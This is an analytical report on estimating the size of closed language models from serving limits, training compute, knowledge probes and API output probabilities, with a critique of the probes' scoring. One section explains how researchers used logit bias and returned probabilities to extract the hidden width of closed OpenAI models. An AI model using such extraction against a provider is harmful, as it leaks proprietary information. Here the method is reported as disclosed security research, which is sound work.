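| 72-chip GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 1 | 10 trillion | 21 trillion |

These are limits on efficient service, and developers sometimes exceed them. GPT-4's leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters exceeds both limits for the H100, the newest of these chips when OpenAI released the model. Nesov's explanation is that slow output mattered less before models wrote out long chains of reasoning. Chinese developers have also spread experts across many servers and accepted the loss of efficiency.

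The memory limit gives no active count, so Nesov estimated that from training compute. If a developer trains on r tokens per active parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 6rN², and therefore

active parameters = √(training compute / 6r)

Nesov took the best r to be 120 tokens per parameter for a sparsity factor of about 8, three times the 40 that Meta's experiments suggested for a dense model the size of Llama 3 405B.

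For Anthropic's Mythos 5, Nesov assumed 1.3e27 FLOP of training compute, based on a guess at how many chips Anthropic could spare for three months in late 2025. The formula gives 1.3 trillion active parameters, and a sparsity factor of 8 brings the total to about 10 trillion. At 8 bits per parameter, that just fits in half the memory of a GB300 rack. The industry estimate of 8 trillion is close, but neither figure comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weak evidence.

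Other forum users disputed several of the assumptions. One asked why closed models should have a sparsity factor near 8 when most large open models have factors of 20 or more. Nesov replied that Chinese developers lacked the compute to train models with many active parameters and compensated with more total parameters. Nesov estimated that GPT-5 had 300 to 900 billion total parameters, reasoning that OpenAI still needed to run it on older servers. From nearly the same public evidence, the user who had asked about sparsity argued for about 2 trillion, because OpenAI could have planned for newer chips and 4-bit parameters.

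### How the estimate for Claude Opus changed

Nesov guessed that Anthropic had built Claude Opus 4.0 to 4.8 from one base model, trained with 3e26 FLOP. That is about three months of 8-bit training on 50,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the formula gives about 650 billion active parameters. Nesov put the total at 3 trillion parameters, the limit for a group of 64 Trainium 2 chips at 8-bit precision.

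One reader objected that Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as Opus 4.0 and wrote faster, which suggested a smaller model. Nesov answered that Anthropic had few of the Trainium groups when it launched Opus 4.0 and had to run it on less suitable hardware. If so, the price and speed changed a great deal while the size stayed the same. Another reader pointed out that Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6. Nesov accepted this as evidence for a new base model but thought its size could still be the same.

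Then Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 1e26 FLOP. Replying the next day to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov concluded that this probably covered Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and lowered the estimate to about 450 billion active parameters. Four assumptions changed with it:

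| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips used for training | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving the model | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |

The new training assumptions imply about 7.5e25 FLOP, a quarter of the old figure, because halving the number of chips and moving to 16-bit arithmetic each halve the compute. The estimated active parameter count falls only by a factor of √2, which comes from the smaller number of chips. Halving the tokens per parameter exactly cancels the effect of 16-bit arithmetic on the active count.

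The fourth change keeps the estimate consistent with Anthropic's profits. Nesov's original figures implied a margin of 83–84% on Opus 4.8, in line with SemiAnalysis's claim of over 80%. A smaller model at the same utilisation would cost less to run, so the margin would be higher. But the cost of reading a token depends on active parameters divided by utilisation, so a model with 450 billion active parameters at 40% utilisation costs almost the same to run as one with 650 billion at 60% or 325 billion at 30%. Prices and margins therefore can't be used to tell these three cases apart, and the agreement with SemiAnalysis doesn't favour 650 billion over the other two.

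The revised figure is still a guess, because Anthropic's disclosure doesn't determine the number of tokens per parameter. Nesov suspects that the company trains some models well past the point that is best for their size. If it used 240 tokens per parameter, 7.5e25 FLOP would give about 230 billion active parameters. Nesov didn't revise the total parameter count. If it is still 3 trillion, the revised active count raises the sparsity factor from 4.6 to 6.7.

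### Hidden width from output probabilities

In early 2024, two research teams showed that they could directly measure one dimension of a closed model through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model. Many APIs could return the probabilities that a model gave to its most likely next tokens.

The output head turns a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 scores. In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 3, each output is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the outputs lie on one plane. A researcher can recover the width by collecting enough outputs and counting the independent directions in which they vary.

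The APIs returned only a few probabilities at a time, but they let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. Researchers could raise the scores of different tokens in turn to see probabilities that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the idea on open models. On five of six they found the width to within one. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, because the model really uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its closed models:

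| Model | Width | Approximate cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked that the last two stay unpublished. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated a width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

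Carlini and colleagues note only that width is often correlated with total parameters. For a dense model the link is fairly close, because the number of parameters per layer grows with the square of the width and wider models usually have more layers. In a sparse model, the developer can add experts without changing the width at all:

| Width | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
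| 2,880 | gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 2,880 | gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |
| 4,096 | LLaMA 7B (dense) | About 7 billion | About 7 billion |
| 4,096 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |
| 7,168 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| 7,168 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| 7,168 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

A gpt-3.5-turbo with a width of 4,096 could therefore have 7 billion parameters or nearly 50 billion. The measurement can still rule out some claims. For instance, if two models have different widths, one can't be a compressed copy of the other unless the developer altered the last layer.

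OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated OpenAI's change to 3 March 2024. Logit bias still affected which tokens the model wrote, but no longer changed the probabilities that the API returned. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, linked the change to the recovery of model widths.

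Providers have other defences, such as adding noise to the probabilities or refusing requests that combine them with logit bias. They can also fake the width by adding dimensions filled with low-level noise, which is how Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that, even without deception, the measured width can overstate the number of dimensions carrying information if an earlier part of the network passes the data through a narrower layer.

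Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should consider leaving such access open, because customers could use the pattern of outputs to identify which model a provider was running and detect unannounced changes to it.

### What can distort an estimate

| Confounder | What the provider does | Effect on an estimate that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Stores parameters at 4 bits when the estimate assumes 8 | Speed and memory give half the true total |
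| Speculative decoding | Produces about three tokens per pass | Speed gives as little as a third of the true total |
| Batching | Runs small batches to offer faster output | Speed gives too low a total, because each step reads fewer experts |
| High margin | Keeps 90% when the estimate assumes 70% | Price gives three times the true active count |
| Subsidy | Sells at cost when the estimate assumes a 70% margin | Price gives less than a third of the true active count |
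| Cheaper chips | Owns chips at two-thirds of the assumed rental price | Price gives two-thirds of the true active count |
| Long prompts | Spends extra arithmetic on attention | Price gives too high an active count |

A provider that moves from 8-bit to 4-bit parameters can fit more conversations in memory, run larger batches and either cut its price or keep a higher margin. An outsider who sees the price fall can't tell whether the model shrank. Epoch AI's serving estimates use Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for closed models. Epoch AI notes that the results depend on the choice of model, number format and speculative decoding settings, and that little is known about how the closed models differ.

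Combining price and speed helps only when their errors are independent. Quantisation and newer chips affect both, so two estimates that agree may be wrong for the same reason. Margins affect only the price, so a high margin could explain why the price implies a much larger model than the speed does, though small batches could produce the same gap.

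## Estimating a closed model's size from what it knows

Researchers have tried to estimate a closed model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts, which depends much less on the provider's chips, margins and software than its price or speed does. In April 2026, one researcher used this method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion total parameters. Two others corrected the scoring and removed faulty questions, which lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. The first researcher has since revised the original estimate to 4.7 trillion.

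### Why facts take up parameters

A model can calculate a sum it has never seen, but it has to memorize facts such as the year a small museum opened, and it can store only a limited amount of information per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies with random details that couldn't be guessed. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one year out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so storing each such date would use about five parameters.

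In principle, then, a model that stores F bits of facts has at least F / 2 parameters. But nobody can ask a model about everything it knows, and the number of bits per parameter varies. It fell to 1 when each fact came up only 100 times in training. Mixing in seven times as much junk text as useful text cut the capacity for useful facts by a further factor of 20, although labelling the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of 2. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

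How much a model of a given size can recall also depends on how long it was trained. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment which implied that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. That estimate came from models trained for 50 to 200 passes over their data, and recall was still improving at up to 1,000 passes.

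### Li's test and its regression

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, compared closed models with open ones of known size to avoid choosing a number of bits. The test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 5 one about the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and tier 7 one about which country Tadekho Hill is in.

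Six "landmark" models of increasing size define the tiers. For example, a tier 4 question is one that Qwen 3 235B answers correctly and Qwen 3 32B doesn't. None of the six can answer a tier 7 question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the landmark for tier 6, so it scores well there by construction, and Li left it out of the main table of estimates.

A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. Some questions require both a computer scientist's field and a piece of supporting evidence, and the field alone scores 0.5. The overall score is the average of the seven tier averages.

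Each tier separates models over a limited range of sizes. Below that range they know almost none of the answers, and above it they know nearly all. Averaging the tiers gives a score that rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size. Li fitted that line to 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where N is total parameters in billions. Ten times as many parameters add 14.7 percentage points. To estimate a closed model's size, solve for N:

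log₁₀(N) = (score − 0.132) / 0.147

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which gives a logarithm of 3.99 and a size of about 9.8 trillion parameters. Li's unrounded figures give 9.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

The fit has an R² of 0.917, meaning that size accounts for about 92% of the variation in scores. But the largest model is more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest, so a line can fit well overall and still be far off for individual models. Li measured these errors by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and about one estimate in eight was off by more than a factor of 3. The method estimated Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

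The estimate is also sensitive to small differences in score. A difference of one percentage point changes it by 17%, and a five-point increase more than doubles it. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also an extrapolation, because the estimated size is six times that of the largest model used in the fit.

Elon Musk put both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters. Li's estimates were 2.1 and 3.2 trillion, so the method did reasonably well on this one outside check.

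### Total parameters predict recall better than active ones

Among the 37 sparse models in the original fit, R² was 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active parameters. Under the storage argument, total parameters should fit better because a fact can be stored in any expert, including those that are inactive for most tokens.

The difference in R² exaggerates the advantage of total parameters over active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked the paper, point out that most of the active counts fall between about 10 and 40 billion, a narrow range that by itself lowers R². When they compared prediction errors, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. They still agree with the conclusion, because a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones scores like a dense model with 600 billion.

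An estimate from recall therefore gives total parameters and can't be used for N in 6ND. If GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion total parameters, it would have about 45 billion active parameters at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sparsity and about 230 billion at the sparsity reported in the GPT-4 leak.

### The replication

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two problems that changed the estimates.

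The first was a floor. Li's paper stated that a tier's score could go below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. That changes the scores of small models most, yet it inflates the estimates for large ones:

1. Small models guess. Asked when an obscure bridge opened, a model with under a billion parameters tends to invent a year, which costs it a point. Suppose it averages 0.35 on the easiest tier and −0.51 on the other six. Its overall score is then −0.39, about what Benjamin and Lawrence found for models of this size.
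2. The floor turns the six negative tier scores into zeros. The overall score becomes 0.35 / 7 = 0.05, which matches the floored data.
3. Models above 500 billion parameters know more and guess less, so the floor raises their scores only from about 0.51 to 0.57.
4. The gap between small and large open models shrinks from 0.90 to 0.52, which makes the fitted line flatter.
5. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. If one model scores 10 points more than another, it comes out 4.8 times as large with the floor and 2.3 times as large without it.

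The second problem was that some questions were faulty. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, although their breakdown by source adds up to 133. In 86 cases, at least two well-cited researchers shared the name in the question. In 45 others, the name matched at least three entries in Wikidata. One question was which country Cape Simpson is in. The listed answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Most of the faulty questions were in the harder tiers, which matter most for telling the largest models apart.

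With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.46 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, and R² fell to 0.815. Removing the floor accounts for most of the drop in the estimate. Li calculated that this change alone lowers it from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion. The starting figure is 8.8 rather than 9.7 trillion because this calculation uses the version of GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning.

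One reader asked why removing the floor was more correct, since any scoring formula is arbitrary and this one fits the open models worse. It's a fair objection. The mismatch between paper and code was an error of reporting, and it doesn't establish which rule is better. The larger models of known size give some evidence:

| Model | True total (billions) | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
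| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |

The corrected estimates are off by a factor of at most 1.6, and the original ones by a factor of up to 3. Four models are too few to establish which set is more accurate, particularly as Li used two of them as landmarks. Benjamin and Lawrence take the change as a sign that the method is unreliable, and they don't defend 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's true size.

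### Li's reply and revision

Li agreed in a comment on the post. He said that AI agents had produced the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, without outside review, and that he had chosen the scoring rule that best fitted the open models. The ten combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set he listed gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that, for now, the test "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

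The revised version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* drops 89 questions, adds four open models and removes the penalty for wrong answers, which now score zero, as refusals do. No tier's score can be negative, so the floor no longer has any effect.

| Version | Questions | Wrong answer | Floor | GPT-5.5 | 90% range | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April 2026 | 1,400 | −1 | Yes | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion | 4.0 trillion |
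| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1,269 | −1 | No | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Li, revised | 1,311 | 0 | No effect | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15 trillion | 0.54 trillion |

Li now describes the test as good for orders of magnitude and relative rankings. The table gives reason to doubt the rankings when the models come from different developers. GPT-5.5 is 2.4 times the size of Opus 4.7 in the first row, 1.3 times in the second and nearly 9 times in the third.

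The score and the fitted line should also come from the same version of the test. The README in the public code for Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026) gives the line a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218, while the revised paper gives 0.159 and 0.242. GPT-5.5's revised score of 82.6% corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters on the paper's line and about 12 trillion on the README's. The README also includes an example that estimates GPT-4.1 at 400 billion parameters, compared with 2.2 trillion in the paper.

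### What else changes the score

Developers train some models to decline when unsure, and under the revised scoring, refusals are scored as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. Refusals are a likelier explanation for the drop than size, since Sonnet 4 declined 85% of tier 5 questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. If size were the cause, Sonnet 4 would be about 22 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet.

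Penalising wrong answers has the opposite effect, because it favours cautious models over those that guess. The penalty therefore partly determines which developer appears to have the larger model. GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, is estimated at four times the size of Opus 4.7 with no penalty, the same size with a penalty of 1, and slightly smaller with a penalty of 2 (all with the floor).

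**Later training.** Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as an update to Opus 4 made by further training, so the two should be the same size. The two models also gave the same wrong answer to 8 of the 9 questions that both got wrong, which unrelated models hardly ever do. Yet the original method estimated 1.4 trillion parameters for Opus 4 and 3.2 trillion for Opus 4.1.

**Training data.** The method assumes that obscure facts appear about equally often in the training data of closed and open models. A model trained on more copies of rare documents will look larger than it is, while one trained on synthetic exercises in place of web text will look smaller. A commenter on LessWrong expects this shift to synthetic data to become more common. The hard questions also add bias, since 43% of those in tiers 5 to 7 are about computer scientists. Li found that models can recall facts about such people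 mainly when a popular tool or much-copied tutorial carries their name.

**Reasoning modes.** Letting a model write out its reasoning first adds only about 2 points on average, mostly on questions of medium difficulty. It seems to help the model retrieve facts it has already stored. The effect can be much larger for individual models. In the original scoring, it raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 2.4 to 5.3 trillion parameters and the estimate for Grok 4.20 from 110 to 540 billion. Li's main table used whichever version scored higher. Without the floor and the faulty questions, the two estimates differed by a factor of only 1.2 for Opus 4.6 but still by 3.9 for Grok 4.20.

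**Search tools.** A model that can look up answers doesn't need to store them. No model got more than about 28% of tier 7 questions right, which suggests that none was searching the web during Li's tests. That inference will weaken as models improve, and an outsider can't see what a provider's service does before it answers. The questions and answers are also public now, so future models may have trained on them.

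### Estimates from other tests

Ordinary benchmarks are worse guides to size. Li compared four of them with his own test on the same open models:

| Benchmark | Models | R² with size | R² of Li's test | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 points |
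| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 points |

The last column matters most. On GPQA Diamond, models of the same size gain about 24 points a year, so a line fitted to last year's models would greatly overestimate the size of this year's. But recall of obscure facts at a given size has hardly changed since 2023. Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn this result in several ways and couldn't. Older open models can therefore still help calibrate a factual test.

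Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, went to the other extreme and used texts that almost every model has seen many times, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model fragments of different lengths from many such texts and record how often it predicts the next word correctly.
2. Do the same with obscure texts, to measure how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised.
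3. Combine the hundreds of results into the single number, z, that best separates the models.
4. Fit size = A × e^(Bz) to models of known size, then apply the formula to closed ones.

On 19 dense models this gave an R² of 0.95. A separate test that compares two models directly was right in about 90% of the cases where it rated one as larger. Nikolić treats the results as lower bounds, and they held for all 16 open sparse models in the study. Using famous texts reduces the problem of unequal training data and avoids questions with disputed answers. But the method depends on size mattering more than length of training or later fine-tuning, and a lower bound can't rule out a rumour that a model is very large.

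### What a sound version would need

Benjamin and Lawrence consider the basic idea sound, and the remaining problems look fixable:

- Fix the scoring rule and question filters before testing any closed model. Choosing the rule with the best R² doesn't help much, because rules with an R² above 0.9 gave GPT-5.5 anywhere from about 2 to 9 trillion parameters.
- Treat refusals as unknown. Scoring them first as wrong and then as right gives a range, and asking the model to guess anyway can narrow it. Pine AI's code includes notes on a second version with such a range.
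- Use hard questions from many fields, have people check the answers, and keep some of the questions secret. Li estimates that generating a new set takes a few hours.
- Test every model without search, and compare reasoning models only with other reasoning models.
- Calibrate with more very large models. Li's revised fit stops at 1.6 trillion parameters and includes no model released after mid-June 2026, so predicting the size of the larger Kimi K3, released in July, would be a direct test of the extrapolation.

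## Testing the claim that frontier models shrank after GPT-4

In December 2024, Erdil argued that the leading language models had shrunk roughly tenfold since GPT-4. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with a leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The claim is probably right for the total parameters of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models from mid-2024 to early 2025. Active parameters probably fell by less, and training compute may not have fallen at all.

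### The claim and its proposed causes

OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters for GPT-1 to 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, the largest models would have had about 8 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, which Erdil rounds to "close to 10 trillion".

He estimated the sizes of the two closed models from their prices and speeds. He also pointed to open-weight models, whose sizes anyone can check. Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B were the two best at the time, according to an index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Both did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4.

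Erdil suggested several causes:

- After ChatGPT took off, developers had to spend much more on running models. A small model trained on extra text costs less to run than a larger one of equal ability, even if it costs more to train. Meta, for example, kept its model at 70 billion parameters from Llama 2 to Llama 3 but increased the training text from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion.
- Developers can distil a large model, for instance by training a small one on text that the large one writes.
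- DeepMind's Chinchilla study had persuaded developers to train smaller models on more text.
- Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, so each token has to be cheap and fast.
- Developers can spend compute on generating better training data instead of on a larger model.

The Chinchilla explanation fits the dates poorly. The GPT-4 leak implies 46 training tokens per active parameter, more than twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20, so OpenAI had apparently already moved to training on more tokens per parameter with GPT-4.

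Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. This is doubtful for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as denying that any larger or more expensive model was involved in Sonnet's training. OpenAI may still have distilled GPT-4o.

The demand for cheap inference is the most convincing cause. OpenAI was already thinking along these lines in April 2023, when Sam Altman compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end (The Decoder, *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*).

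### The decline by three measures

The table compares five later models with GPT-4. The active parameter counts for both closed models follow Epoch AI's assumption, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), that GPT-4o uses a quarter of its parameters on each token. The compute figures are Epoch AI's, except the one for Llama 3.3 70B, which comes from 6ND with 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
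|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 2.1e25 FLOP |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion (9 times fewer) | 50 billion, assumed (5.6 times fewer) | 3.8e25 (1.8 times more) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion (4.5 times fewer) | 100 billion, assumed (2.8 times fewer) | 3.6e25 (1.7 times more) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (4.4 times fewer) | 405 billion (1.4 times more) | 3.8e25 (1.8 times more) |
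| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion (15 times fewer) | 123 billion (2.3 times fewer) | 2.1e25 (the same) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion (26 times fewer) | 70 billion (4 times fewer) | 6.3e24 (3.3 times less) |

All five models have far fewer total parameters than GPT-4. Erdil allowed for a twofold error in the estimate of GPT-4o's size, which would make it between 4.5 and 18 times smaller than GPT-4.

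The decline in active parameters is smaller and less certain. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Erdil's examples of the smaller frontier models, does more arithmetic per token than GPT-4 because it is dense. GPT-4o's active parameter count depends on its sparsity factor, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. It would have 31 billion active parameters with GPT-4's factor, a ninefold decline, and 200 billion if it were dense, a decline of less than a third.

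From GPT-3 to GPT-4, total parameters grew tenfold, but active parameters grew only 1.6-fold, from 175 to 280 billion. Part of the rise and fall in Erdil's account therefore comes from comparing a sparse GPT-4 with dense models before and after it.

Four of the five models show no drop in training compute. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2, so the apparent increases could easily be estimation error. Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train provides a second check. If that means $20 to $50 million, and chips cost $2 an hour and ran at 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, the money would have bought 1.4e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP, a range that includes GPT-4's figure.

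The estimates for GPT-4o are harder to reconcile. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 127 trillion training tokens to use 3.8e25 FLOP, more than eight times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Even with 100 billion active parameters, it would need 63 trillion. Either GPT-4o has more active parameters than the table lists or its training took less compute. With 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it would have used 9e24 FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's total. So GPT-4o may be smaller than GPT-4 by all three measures.

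### Estimates that disagree

According to Benjamin and Lawrence, Li's original test of obscure facts put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, which would still make it smaller than GPT-4, but only by a factor of 2.5. The same test put o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in full the same month as Erdil's article, at 3.5 trillion. If that estimate were right, OpenAI's best model at the time would have been nearly twice the size of GPT-4, and the claim that frontier models shrank would be wrong.

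The figure for o1 is weak evidence, though, because letting a model reason before answering could make its estimated size several times larger in that version of the test. It seems plausible that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. If so, the two should be about the same size, and at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

Judging by its speed alone, GPT-4o could have as many as 1.5 trillion parameters, as calculated earlier, but its low price would then be hard to explain.

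tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* describes the models of mid-2024 as 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4, but it takes the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude from Epoch AI, so its agreement with Erdil's article isn't independent evidence for Erdil's figures.

### Erdil's predictions and what followed

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. He made two predictions with probabilities:

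1. Most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4 (80%).
2. Over the three years after their release, frontier models would grow by less than a factor of 10 (60%).

**The models of 2025.** xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Elon Musk later put it at 3 trillion parameters, which supports the first prediction. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the same month. It hasn't published the model's size, but the price suggests that GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which are 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's launch prices. If size rose in proportion to price, GPT-4.5 would have 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

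Estimates of training compute also suggest that GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4. tmychow puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, while Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP is three times GPT-4's. If OpenAI kept the same number of tokens per active parameter, active parameters would have grown by the square root of the increase in compute, to between about 490 and 890 billion.

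GPT-4.5 didn't start a lasting return to larger models. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model, and in August it released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was a smaller model with more training after pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new methods for training models to reason let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors and had little time to apply those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

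A shortage of chips was another obstacle. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have taken about 800,000 H100s for months. The shortage explains why training compute didn't jump a hundredfold, but it doesn't show that models had to be small, since extra experts can add many parameters but little training compute.

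Grok 3 was larger than GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 very probably was too, so the first prediction was right about the direction for at least some developers. It can't be scored properly because it is still unknown whether "most" models of that generation were larger. Outside estimates for GPT-5 range from 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters, and Anthropic hasn't published a size for Claude Opus 4.

**Open-weight models.** Published parameter totals rose again with large sparse models. DeepSeek-V3 came out two weeks after Erdil's article with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 passed 1 trillion in July 2025. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion in July 2026, was the first open-weight model in the earlier tables to exceed GPT-4's reported total. But the largest open sparse models still have fewer active parameters than GPT-4 reportedly had. K3 has 104 billion, which is 37% of GPT-4's reported count.

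**The closed models of 2026.** Industry estimates give about 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two models as the same apart from their safeguards. If that is correct, the estimates can't both be right. The article also says that the models cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8. The higher price is consistent with a larger model but doesn't determine its size.

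The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is no clearer, since the two revised estimates based on its recall of obscure facts, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters, fall on either side of GPT-4's size. Li's revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* considers it plausible that several closed models are larger than the study's largest open model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. An estimate of GPT-5.5's size is also weak evidence of GPT-5's size. Li found that successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 shared so few wrong answers that OpenAI may have retrained the model each time.

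The second prediction runs until about 2028 and looks likely to come true. Tenfold growth from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters would mean 30 trillion, but the largest reported plans are for about 10 trillion. Erdil also guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given more time to reason, would be better value than a 100-trillion-parameter model, which he estimated would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens. Nothing reported since contradicts him.

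### Omdia's figure of 5% a year

In 2026 the market research firm Omdia reported a much longer slowdown. According to the summary in Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026), frontier models' parameter counts grew more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2021, but had grown by only about 5% a year since then. At that rate, parameter counts would rise by about 28% in five years.

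Omdia's announcement, which BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) reprints, doesn't specify whether the count is total or active. Known models give some indication:

| Count | 2021 model | Model available in spring 2026 | Approximate change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Switch-C, 1.57 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | No change |
| Total | Switch-C, 1.57 trillion | Grok 4, 3 trillion | +13% |
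| Total | Megatron-Turing, 530 billion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | +28% |
| Active | Megatron-Turing, 530 billion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49 billion | −40% |

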